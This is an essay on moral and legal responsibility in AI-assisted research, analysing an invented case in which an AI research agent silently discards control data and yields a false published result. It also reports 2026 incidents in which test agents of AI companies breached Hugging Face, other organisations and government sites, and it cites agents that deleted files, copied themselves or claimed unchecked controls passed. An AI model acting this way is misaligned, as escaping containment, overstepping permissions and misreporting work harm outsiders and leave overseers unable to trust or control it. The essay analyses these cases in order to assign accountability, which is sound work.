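# Responsibility in Science When Researchers Build AI and When AI Produces Research Results

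## Scientists as developers and users of AI, and what responsibility means

Responsibility in science covers what researchers owe one another and the public: honest methods, repeatable results and an explanation when a result fails. Some scientists design and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while others use them to measure things, suggest hypotheses, analyse data and sometimes write the paper. Some groups do both. In the Royal Society and National Academy of Sciences' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025), the organisers ask both developers and users to engage with the technology responsibly. That request does not settle what each is responsible for when a result turns out to be wrong. A hypothetical project makes this question easier to examine.

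### An invented project

Suppose a university laboratory wants to find an approved drug that makes a resistant strain of bacteria vulnerable to penicillin again, and it buys access to a company's language model. A language model is one kind of trained model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure adjusts these numbers, over many examples, until the program's outputs come close to the right answers. Since nobody writes down a rule for the program to follow, it can settle on a wrong one without anyone noticing. In a well-known illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a model trained on pictures of wolves only in snow and huskies only in towns may sort pictures by the snow, and then label a wolf in a town as a husky. A language model works with text, computing which words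 are likely to follow the words so far. It can also produce computer code and laboratory protocols, because these are text too.

The laboratory's tool builder, a postdoctoral researcher, adapts the model by training it further on ten years of the group's protocols. She then writes a program that passes the model's output to other software and feeds the results back to the model as new text. The language model is now the core of an AI research agent, a system that carries out several steps of research by itself. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) makes a similar distinction, describing agentic systems as language models with the added ability to plan subtasks and use outside resources such as web searches, databases and code execution.

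The agent proposes an antihistamine, plans the experiment to test it and writes the script that analyses the readings. A doctoral student fills the plates, with 96 small wells each. The agent's plan puts 36 of the 44 control wells, which hold bacteria and penicillin but no antihistamine, on the rim of the plate. The rim warms up sooner in the incubator, so bacteria grow more there, and the drug appears to have slowed growth in the treated wells further in. The other eight control wells are also further in, and their low readings would have revealed the error, but the script classes them as outliers and drops them. The agent drafts a paper, the principal investigator (the head of the laboratory) revises it, and a journal publishes it. A second laboratory then tries for seven months to repeat the result and fails.

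| Party | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The model sometimes drops awkward data when a user asks for a clear result. The documentation has a paragraph on this. Staff knew nothing about this laboratory. | The model, its documentation, the terms of use |
| Tool builder | The model had written its own outlier rule. She had tested the agent only on old plates that people had laid out. | The agent's permissions; a forced stop before any exclusion of data |
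| Principal investigator | Rims distort readings. She had read the draft, not the code or the log. | Whether to repeat the experiment, whether to submit |
| Student | The graphs had fewer points than the plates had wells. He asked, and the tool builder told him that the agent had passed its tests. | He could ask again or lay out one plate himself. He could not stop the submission. |
| University | Many groups had bought such tools, and few had any training in them. | Rules, training, paid time for checking |
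| Journal | The manuscript, with one sentence disclosing the use of AI | Whether to demand the code, the log and the raw readings |

No single party had enough facts to see the error, though together they had more than enough. A similar failure occurred in the 1980s, when the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, contributing to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the engineers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Many of those involved could have acted differently, so the difficulty of assigning blame does not mean that nobody was responsible.

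The table does not include the agent itself, and some philosophers would object. Floridi and Sanders have argued that a sufficiently interactive, autonomous and adaptive artificial system can be accountable, in the sense that people can correct or delete it when it behaves badly. Johnson replies that this draws attention away from the people who built and deployed the system. Her reply seems right for the invented project. Deleting the agent would not explain why the tool builder let it discard data, and the next agent would probably be able to do the same.

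### Three uses of AI in research

How much the people in a project can still know and change depends on what they use AI for. The most familiar use is to measure or predict one thing. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and its accompanying database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that people generally set the problem for such a model, select its training data and choose the measure of success. A biologist who doubts a prediction can determine the protein's structure in the laboratory and compare the two.

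Other systems propose candidates, such as a molecule, a material or a hypothesis. In SPARK, a system from Cologne for studying tissue images, a language model formulated hypotheses about which features of a tissue matter and turned them into code. Researchers could then use those features to predict a genetic property of tumours. Lotz and Wenzel, who describe the system, stress how narrow its search was. The model could combine only a few cell types and tissue compartments, which came from an earlier processing step based on pathologists' annotations. SPARK also tested each piece of code on ten small images, with up to three rounds of repair. These tests checked whether the code ran and how fast, but not whether the hypothesis behind it made sense.

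The third use is to let a system run most of a study. Adam, a "robot scientist" that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Denario, a more recent AI research agent, can write an entire paper from a few lines of description. Its developers warn in *The Denario project* (2025) that people could use it to produce many poor papers, and that readers may come to trust results nobody has validated.

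King divides the field more finely into assistants, agentic systems, self-driving laboratories and full "AI Scientists", though he concedes that these classes overlap. The invented project moves from one use to another. The principal investigator had agreed to a tool that would suggest drugs, but by the time of the paper it had also designed the plates, excluded data and drafted the text without anyone having decided that it should.

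### Developers, users and groups that are both

A developer is a scientist or organisation that designs, trains or assembles an AI system for research. A user is a scientist who relies on such a system to produce or check part of a result. The model company is only a developer, and the principal investigator and the student are users. The tool builder is both, because she assembled the agent and is also an author of the paper, so the laboratory has both roles too. This helps because she knows the agent's weak points better than an outside user would. But she also has a stake in the agent's success, and she was the one who reassured the student when he asked about the missing points.

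Physicists in Germany have tried to write down the duties of both developers and users of AI. Data specialists from the country's research on universe and matter (ErUM), a field that includes particle physics and astronomy, met in Aachen in the summer of 2025. The workshop report, *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues, 2025), takes its guiding principle from one of the talks: "Machines cannot relieve humans of their responsibility." Users are responsible for the scientific results and must check what an AI system returns. They must also record the software, its settings and the prompts, and keep these with the research data. Software developers must provide complete and accessible documentation, and users should be free to correct the faults they find. Team members share accountability for the outcome, and each is responsible for his or her own part.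 Credit goes to the people or organisations that designed, implemented and authorised the use of AI.

A workshop agreed on these points, but nobody has tested whether they prevent errors. They also demand much more of users, who must vouch for the outcome, than of developers, who mostly have to provide documentation. In the invented project, the model company had met that duty by including the warning in its documentation, but nobody in the laboratory had read it.

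Di Bella and colleagues add that researchers must remain able to verify results, which is why they worry about the loss of skills. Lotz and Wenzel state more sharply that only those who are able to check can bear responsibility. This could be read as excusing the principal investigator from responsibility for what the agent's code did, because she cannot follow it. It could also be read as prohibiting her from relying on code that nobody in her group had the skill or time to follow. The second reading fits both positions better, since both insist that responsibility stays with the researchers, but it would rule out much of what laboratories now do.

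*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) gives a simpler rule for laboratories: the individual who deploys an AI tool is fully responsible for verifying its output. But three people deployed the agent. The principal investigator approved it, the tool builder installed it and the student started the runs. Unless the group decides which of them is responsible, the checking will probably fall to the student, who works most closely with the data and has the least say over the paper.

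### Senses of responsibility

Much of the argument about such cases arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility as an obligation, causal responsibility, and moral responsibility. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not deserve blame if he had no reason to expect it. The student who filled the wells that produced the misleading readings is in roughly that position.

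Responsibility as the duty of a role concerns future conduct. The principal investigator has to see that the methods are sound, the student has to report what he notices, and the journal editor has to find competent reviewers. A person can fulfil their duty and still be part of a failure, and the student arguably did his when he asked about the missing points.

Answerability means being able, and obliged, to explain a result and defend it with reasons. Journals that refuse to list AI systems as authors rely on a similar idea. When the second laboratory writes to ask why the controls sat on the rim, the principal investigator is obliged to answer, but she can't when the letter arrives because she never saw the layout. Philosophers also use the word in another way. For David Shoemaker, answerability concerns a person's evaluative judgments, roughly what she took to be good reasons for acting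 or thinking as she did. In this sense, the principal investigator would have to say why she thought reading the draft was enough, and she can do that.

Accountability means owing an account to someone who may demand it and impose consequences. The student owes one to his supervisor, and she owes one to the university, the journal and whoever funded the work. The model company owes its customers whatever the contract provides, but the second laboratory is not a customer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum complained in the 1990s that software companies claimed ownership of their products while using their licences to disclaim any accountability for quality. She also distinguished accountability from liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. People looking for someone liable can stop once they find a person to pay, without holding anyone else responsible. Accountability,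 as she understood it, extends to everyone who had a part in the outcome.

Liability typically requires fault. On Joel Feinberg's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the act must have caused the harm and must have made it inappropriately likely. Some laws impose a duty to pay without any fault, so a person or company can be liable without being to blame. Probably no one would have to compensate the second laboratory for its seven months. Legal claims would be more likely if doctors had given patients the antihistamine because of the paper.

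### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness, the last of these senses, means deserving blame for an outcome. Philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over what she did and knew enough about it.

The principal investigator had no control over which wells the script dropped at the moment it dropped them, but she had full control over whether the paper was submitted. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control is among the most influential, do not require that she could have done otherwise. They require only that her decision came from a process of her own that responds to reasons. On ordinary assumptions about her, it did, since she would have held the paper back if the student had brought her his question. The student had no such control over the submission and could decide only whether to pursue his question.

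*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the case of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems not to deserve blame. The entry lists four things he might need to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives open to him. Philosophers often require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Ignorance generally does not fully excuse him if he is to blame for it, for instance because he threw away the instructions or ignored a sign above the button. The principal investigator did not know about the eight wells, but she had not opened the log, and the tool builder had not read the company's documentation.

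Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have each argued that blame for acting in ignorance must trace back to a knowing wrong, which may be rare. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for some earlier act or omission that produced it. She is to blame for that only if she knew at the time that it was wrong. If she did not know, that ignorance needs the same kind of explanation, and so on backwards. On this argument, if the principal investigator sincerely believed that reading the draft was enough, she is not to blame.

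Critics reply that a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food does seem to deserve blame, even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy. They add that if only conscious awareness counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. This second reply applies especially to research with AI, where a laboratory head who never opened a log would be safer from blame than one who did. Some philosophers therefore hold that the capacity to become aware can be enough for blame.

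The principal investigator arguably had that capacity. Lotz and Wenzel observe that the records of an agent's steps are usually too long for a person to review, so it may be unreasonable to expect her to have found the eight wells there. But she knew that rims distort readings, and she could have discovered the error more easily by running one more plate with the controls spread evenly across it, which would have made the effect disappear. That makes a fair case for blaming her, and a weaker one for blaming the student, who knew less and had asked. Some philosophers conclude that when no such test is available to anyone, there can be nobody to blame for the outcome.

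## What developers of research AI answer for

Suppose the second laboratory in the invented project complained to the model company about its seven lost months. The company would probably reply that it sells a general tool and that other people decided what to do with it. Behind this reply is an argument with three premises:

1. The tool is neutral, since it can serve good and bad purposes alike.
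2. The user chooses the purpose.
3. The developer cannot foresee what the user will choose.

The argument that developers are not responsible for later use of their tools fits research AI less well than it fits many simple tools, for which it seems right. Hardly anyone would blame a microscope maker, for example, because a customer published faked images.

### Neutrality and choice

When people call a tool neutral, they may mean only that it can both help and harm. Scientists call this the dual-use problem, and *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* applies the term to programs that predict the properties of chemicals. Most research AI is neutral in this sense, but that doesn't excuse anyone. Neutrality would excuse developers only if nothing they did affected which uses are easy. Developers of trained models do affect this when they choose the training data, what the training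 rewards and who gets access. For instance, users did not give the model company's product its tendency to drop awkward data.

The second premise is true of deliberate misuse, but one person's guilt does not absolve others. If a man tells a pharmacist whom he plans to kill and the pharmacist sells him poison anyway, the pharmacist shares the blame for the murder, and the buyer is no less guilty. The premise also does little to excuse a developer when the harm is accidental. The principal investigator chose to look for a drug, but not to discard eight control wells. The user of an AI research agent sets the goal, but the system chooses many of the steps, in ways its developer shaped.

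### What a developer can foresee

The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise. To be responsible, a developer needs to foresee only the kind of use, not that a particular person will misuse a model in a particular way, which is rarely possible. Car makers, similarly, cannot name the drivers who will crash, but they know that some will, so they fit seat belts.

Developers of specialised models can often foresee misuse easily. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, observe that many biological models are built for a single task that their developers know from the start. EVEScape, for example, predicts which mutations would help a virus evade the immune system. Such predictions can help people design vaccines, but its developers did not need to see a case of misuse to realise that someone might want to use them for harm. Hanke and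 colleagues contrast this with general-purpose AI, where dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone intending them. A company that builds a general-purpose model could therefore claim to be surprised more plausibly than the developers of a virus model could.

Researchers in basic AI seem to have the best excuse, but at least some of them can foresee a kind of use for their work, even if they cannot say who will be behind it or when. In focus groups at a German research cluster, 21 people who study the principles of intelligence found it hard to describe any effect their work might have on society. They explained that nobody can know early in a project what will come of it, and that companies and governments decide after publication. Together, these answers would mean that the researchers are never responsible for how others use their results. Yet one professor readily described how small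 advances in recognising faces and emotions could end up in a state's street cameras. The sample was small, and professors sat in the same groups as their own doctoral students, who may have spoken less freely as a result.

Some participants also thought misuse was inevitable because someone else would do the work if they held back. They may be right, in which case one researcher's abstention might not prevent much. But a researcher who proceeds for this reason is still responsible for contributing to whatever follows, and can still decide how much to publish and what warnings to attach.

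The third premise holds for some basic research. Someone who models how an eye tracks a moving object can't be expected to foresee every machine that will use the result decades later. But this excuse is weaker when the research is closer to an application, and weakest when the developer has never asked how the work might be used.

### The drug-discovery experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to search for new medicines, had not asked how its AI could be misused until 2021, when Spiez Laboratory invited it to speak at a conference on the subject. Spiez is the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To prepare, the company's scientists took a model they had built to design drugs while avoiding toxicity and changed it to favor toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000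 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported this in 2022.

Nobody made any of the molecules. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how many candidates would result, but it did not show that any of them was toxic. The figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions and does not measure how hard it would be to turn one of the candidates into a weapon.

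The study is better evidence about foresight. Ekins reproduces the article in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In it, the researchers admit that "the thought had never previously struck us", although they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. They call themselves naive, but an invitation to a conference was enough to make them see the danger, so they could have foreseen the misuse earlier.

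It is harder to say whether this ignorance was their fault. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their explanation that nobody trains people in drug discovery to consider misuse and that machine-learning research does not require it. That is at least a partial excuse for a company that had spent decades trying to keep toxic molecules out of medicines. It is a much weaker excuse for anyone who has entered the field since, because the researchers' article attracted wide attention. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they also briefed the White House's science office.

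The authors asked scientists to describe the wider impact of their work in grant applications, and universities to teach students, especially in computing, how others might misuse AI. They wanted a hotline for reporting anyone who develops toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also recommended that developers keep models on their own computers and let outsiders use them through an interface, so that developers can see and refuse requests. Hendrix, in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, also reports their call for an industry code of conduct, under which companies would train their staff and secure their technology. A later list of ten recommendations in Ekins's slides includes waiting lists for access, a human in the loop, and a statement in each publication of how others could misuse the work.

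All of these duties concern future conduct. The authors did not claim that a developer who fulfils them would still be to blame if a stranger misused the model, and it is hard to see why that developer would be. They also left some of the harder trade-offs open. For instance, keeping a model behind an interface makes it more difficult for other scientists to examine, and researchers owe each other openness.

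The experiment also raises a question about the responsibility of the researchers who ran it. They withheld details, Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. But this review concerned what to publish after the company had already run the experiment. Ekins has since asked whether it should "have even happened", and he now recommends that researchers weigh the risks and benefits before they start. The warning reached governments and many companies, which counts in the experiment's favour, but it also showed anyone who wanted to do harm that the method was worth trying.

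### Pledges and safeguards in biology

Protein designers tried to agree on their duties without waiting for an accident. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington convened a summit on AI safety in October 2023, and a public statement followed in 2024. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries pledged to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies". The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* puts the number of signatories at over 170. The signatories also promise to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

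The DNA obligation is easy to check, since a laboratory either uses a screening supplier or does not. The promise to avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm is much vaguer, and signatories have to judge their own work. GeekWire noted that researchers from Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, were not among the early signers, though a spokesperson pointed to Google's own AI principles and to a consultation before AlphaFold's release.

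There is little sign that safeguards have become normal. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of the models it catalogued. The figure was 1.4% for biological models other than language models, compared with 95% for the most advanced language models. These numbers do not show that the pledge has failed, since many biological models may need no safeguard. Hanke and colleagues think that most pose no substantial risk, but they also report that developers who add safeguards usually improvise them, and that nobody outside the project tests whether the safeguards work.

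The best-studied safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, as its developers had intended. This is further evidence against the claim that tools are neutral, because the developers decided what the model would be bad at.

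*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that leaving viral proteins out of the training data is moderately effective, but that someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data can overcome it. This matters most for models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Once developers release such a model, they can't withdraw it or see how people use it. They gave up that control knowingly, so they can't later plead a lack of it.

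Most of what a developer can do therefore has to happen before release, and some of it before training. Hanke and colleagues propose a review at the planning stage for models that will probably have a dangerous ability or be trained on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would score the risks and benefits, combine the scores and recommend proportionate precautions. As a last resort, they could advise against building the model. The review would be voluntary at first. At a university, the principal investigator would have to request it, and Hanke and colleagues concede that some might not do so, to protect their funding. They also worry that slow or inconsistent reviews could drive projects to places with weaker oversight.

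Nobody has yet shown that such reviews reduce harm, and few rules require them. A 2024 US policy recommended, but did not require, that institutions review computer models that directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens. In May 2025 an executive order called for that policy to be revised or replaced, and a year later no replacement had appeared. The UK's main public research funder recommends independent advice and leaves researchers and their institutions to govern themselves. For now, developers will often have to judge alone what they could reasonably have foreseen.

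### Stating a tool's limits

Users of research AI need an honest account from developers of where a tool fails. AlphaFold's developers built such an account into its output. AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances around that amino acid would match those in a structure determined by experiment. The AlphaFold database shows amino acids that score above 90 in dark blue, those from 70 to 90 in light blue, those from 50 to 70 in yellow, and those below 50 in orange. An orange stretch may have no fixed shape, at least when the protein is on its own.

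Suppose a chemist spends a year designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein, and the pocket depends on a loop to which AlphaFold gave a confidence score of 42 out of 100. The drug fails because the loop does not hold the predicted shape. The picture she worked from showed the loop in orange, the AlphaFold developers' warning of very low confidence. She is at fault because she understood the colours and could have asked a colleague to determine the structure experimentally first.

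It would be less clearly hers if the warning had been hard to interpret. A protein may have two rigid parts that both score above 90 even though their position relative to each other is very uncertain. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate for this, the predicted aligned error, which a user who looks only at the colours will miss. AlphaFold's files also store the confidence score in a column that files of experimental structures usually use for a measure of how uncertain or mobile an atom is. A high number in that column means high confidence in an AlphaFold file, but usually the opposite in an experimental one. Software written for experimental structures can therefore treat the best parts of a prediction as the worst. The developers document this, but a user who has never heard of it could make an honest mistake.

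Other people can also remove the warning. If the tool builder in the invented project had let her agent collect predicted structures and pass on only the coordinates, the student would never have seen a confidence score. The fault would then be mainly the tool builder's, because she had received the warning as a user of AlphaFold and had a duty, as the agent's developer, to pass it on to the student.

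Finally, the score may be wrong. If the loop had scored 95 and still been misplaced, the chemist would have had no warning. AlphaFold's developers would deserve blame only if they knew, or should have known, that the scores were too high for proteins of that kind. Scores only estimate accuracy, so an occasional high score for a wrong prediction doesn't prove carelessness. The chemist might still be partly at fault for spending a year on work that relied on an untested prediction.

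The model company did very little by comparison. A paragraph saying that a model sometimes drops awkward data doesn't let a user tell whether it has done so in a given case. The company might not have been able to attach a reliable confidence score to every line of code the model writes, but it knew about this fault and could have tried to make the model flag any data it left out. A developer who knows of a specific fault should, where possible, put the warning where the fault does damage.

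### Tests that reach outsiders

In all these cases, a user stands between the developer and the harm. In 2026, however, agents that AI companies were testing or training reached organisations that had not agreed to take part. The companies cannot rely on the neutral-tool argument, because each was both the developer and the user of its agents.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for researchers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, whose hacking abilities it had been testing, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI published its report in August,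 alongside reports from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that the earliest dated from April. The public learned of that first one at least three months after it took place. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking abilities and had paused some riskier training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

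Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The companies identified their own systems as the cause, published accounts of what happened and stopped some of their work. In doing so, they accepted causal responsibility and a duty to prevent a repetition. These steps do not yet make them accountable to anyone else, because a company that investigates itself decides what to look for and when to publish. The outside reports on the Hugging Face attack and the inquiry that US Senator Josh Hawley opened in September went further toward such accountability. The companies' apologies and pauses do not settle whether they are liable.

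Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that accountability is unclear when AI research agents facilitate harmful research. It is clearer in these incidents than in most, because in each one a single company built the agents, gave them their task and was responsible for containing them. It is also hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Anyone who tests whether an AI system can break into computers should expect it to break into a real one if the containment fails, just as a laboratory that grows a dangerous virus has to plan for a leak. Each disclosure also made it harder for the next company to claim surprise. How much blame the companies deserve still depends on how good their precautions were.

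Outsiders also have a stronger claim on developers than users do. The chemist chose to rely on AlphaFold and could read its scores, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse it. A developer who runs such a test therefore owes outsiders secure containment, monitoring good enough to detect an escape, and a prompt warning if one happens. Without that warning, an organisation that does not know about the breach cannot repair its systems or alert its customers.

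### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on those who supply and use AI systems, but Article 2 exempts much research to protect scientific freedom. Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development work on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

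The word "sole" limits the first exemption. The tool builder's agent would probably qualify because she assembled it only for the laboratory's research. The company's language model would not, even when a customer uses it for science, because the company sells it for many purposes. If a hospital later used the agent to choose treatments for patients, the exemption would no longer cover it.

The second exemption ends when the system reaches the market or enters service, so a company cannot rely on it when testing a model it has already released. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation probably does not meet this definition, because nobody meant to test it in the real world. If so, the Act's rules on real-world testing would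 apply to a company that openly planned a trial with real organisations, but might not apply to one whose agents reached the same organisations by accident. Paragraph 8 still requires exempt research to comply with other applicable EU law, and the Act does not excuse a company from national laws against computer crime.

The exemptions also depend on what a system is for and whether it has been released, not on how dangerous it is. A university group that builds a model solely for research on how viruses evade immunity could fall outside the Act altogether, even though its members would know better than almost any other developer how it could be misused. Hanke and colleagues found no binding requirement anywhere for such a group to reduce the risk of misuse. For now, that duty is a moral one unless a funder or employer chooses to enforce it.

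## Standing behind a result one cannot fully check

A scientist can read every warning that a model's developers supply and still not know how the model reached its answer. In autumn 2026, several mathematicians said this about proofs that an OpenAI model had written. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, holds that people cannot take moral responsibility for something they do not understand, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. He concludes that if humans cannot understand what an AI has done, they should not publish the paper.

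The same reasoning would apply far beyond mathematics:

1. To take responsibility for a claim, a person must understand the grounds for it.
2. Users of AI often do not understand how a system reached its output.
3. So they often cannot take responsibility for claims that rest on that output, and should not publish them.

Professor Morgan-Thomas sets a similar test in Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?*, asking that authors be able to explain where a conclusion came from, examine its foundations and revise it under scrutiny. An author who can't do this should not sign the paper.

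Either test would have stopped the principal investigator in the invented project from publishing, and the second laboratory would not have lost seven months. But a strict reading would also stop biologists from relying on AlphaFold's predictions, since nobody can fully explain why it places a given loop where it does. Resnik himself seems to want something less strict. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) concede that researchers may not know every decision an agent made, but hold that a human should still take responsibility for the accuracy and validity of its work. He can consistently hold both views only if understanding the grounds for a claim does not require knowing every step that led to it.

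### What scientists already take on trust

Scientists relied on work they could not check long before they had AI. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational. The paper opens with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough.

Scientists are in the same position within their own projects. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, that measured how often high-energy light produces a rare kind of particle. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then divided about 2.5 million photographs among themselves and found 47 of the events they were looking for. No single physicist had the time or expertise to do all this, and many of the authors would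 not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper.

If taking responsibility for a result required personally understanding all the grounds for it, none of the 99 could have done so. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, makes the same point about medical research, where often nobody can answer for a whole paper. Yet it would be odd to say that the physicists should have withheld the measurement. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons for a claim. A physicist in one group could rely on another group's count because she knew its members understood how to make it.

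So the first premise is too strong. A more plausible version is that a person must either understand the grounds for a claim or have good reason to trust someone who does. Users of AI may still find this version hard to satisfy. In the physics experiment, somebody knew where each number came from, and a doubtful coauthor could have asked that person. There may be no such person for the output of a trained model. Its developers can describe how they trained it, but they usually can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that accepting epistemic dependence uncritically can open a gap between knowledge and understanding. Members of a large collaboration can close that gap by talking to one another, but asking other people may not close it when the result comes from a trained model.

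### Reasons to trust a colleague, and which of them carry over

In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that a colleague's word is good evidence only if she is competent and truthful, works carefully, and knows the limits of her own knowledge. These conditions depend partly on her character. Hardwig doubted that fear of getting caught could fully replace good character, because reviewers see the manuscript and not the experiment, and scientists seldom repeat each other's work exactly. Sanctions still give a supervisor some reason to trust a student's readings, since the student knows that inventing them would risk his degree and his career.

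Competence is the condition an AI system can most clearly meet. People can measure how often a model is right by running it on thousands of cases with known answers, sometimes testing it far more thoroughly than they could test a colleague.

Honesty doesn't carry over in the same way. A language model may write "all controls passed" when nothing has checked them. Whether or not that counts as a lie, it is poor evidence that they passed. Resnik and colleagues argue that current agents have no genuine moral understanding or motivation, though they acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar. They also cite cases in which agents deleted files, shared confidential information or made copies of themselves without permission. So a user can't assume that an agent followed its instructions just because its report describes them correctly.

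Some systems offer a partial substitute for a person's knowledge of their own limits. AlphaFold, for example, gives a confidence score that biologists can test against experimental structures. A language model can also express confidence in words, but before relying on a phrase such as "I am certain", a user needs separate evidence that the model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones.

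Sanctions have almost no effect on an AI system, because it has no career to lose. The company behind it can lose customers or be sued, which gives the company a reason to make the system reliable in general, but the company has not vouched for the particular result.

Resnik and colleagues suggest that researchers treat an agent like a graduate student or a postdoc, someone who will make mistakes and needs critical feedback. That is sensible advice about how much to check an agent's work, but it would be bad advice about how much to trust the agent, because several of the reasons for trusting a student are missing. Trust in an agent has to rest almost entirely on evidence of its competence, so a user needs more of that evidence than she would need for a person.

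### How much of the process is opaque

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulations, gave the usual definition of opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about it that matters for judging its result. It is essentially opaque to her if she could not know all of those things, given the kind of being she is.

On this definition, opacity depends on who is looking and when. The script that dropped the eight control wells was opaque to the principal investigator, who had not read it, but the tool builder could have understood it in a few minutes. The full log of the agent's steps was opaque in practice to both of them, because neither had time to read it. The calculations inside the language model were opaque to everyone and may be essentially opaque, because a person could look at each of the model's billions of numbers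 and still not see what they do together.

Resnik conflates these cases in the second premise of the argument. Users rarely know how a language model came to write a particular script, but they can find out what the script does without knowing this. Chemists can accept that benzene is a ring without understanding the daydream in which August Kekulé said the idea had come to him, because the evidence for the ring does not depend on it. When a model produces computer code, a plate layout or a readable proof, a competent person can examine the product and assess its grounds without knowing how the model arrived at it. The principal investigator's problem was that nobody had examined the product.

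Opacity is a more serious obstacle when the output is only a prediction. A predicted protein structure comes with coordinates and confidence scores, but no reasoning that a biologist could follow from the amino acids to the shape. Asking a language model for its reasons does not necessarily help, because the explanation is another output and may not describe the calculation that produced the first one. The user therefore needs grounds for trusting the result that don't depend on knowing how the model produced it. She can determine the structure by experiment. If she can't do that, she has to rely on the model's past accuracy.

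### Reliability without insight

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that a good record can be enough. Their view, computational reliabilism, concerns computer simulations, but philosophers have since applied it to AI. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that yields correct results most of the time. She need not see into the steps. She does need grounds for calling the process reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of them:

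- Tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Checks that a result survives changes in the model or its assumptions.
- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- The judgment of experts who know the subject.

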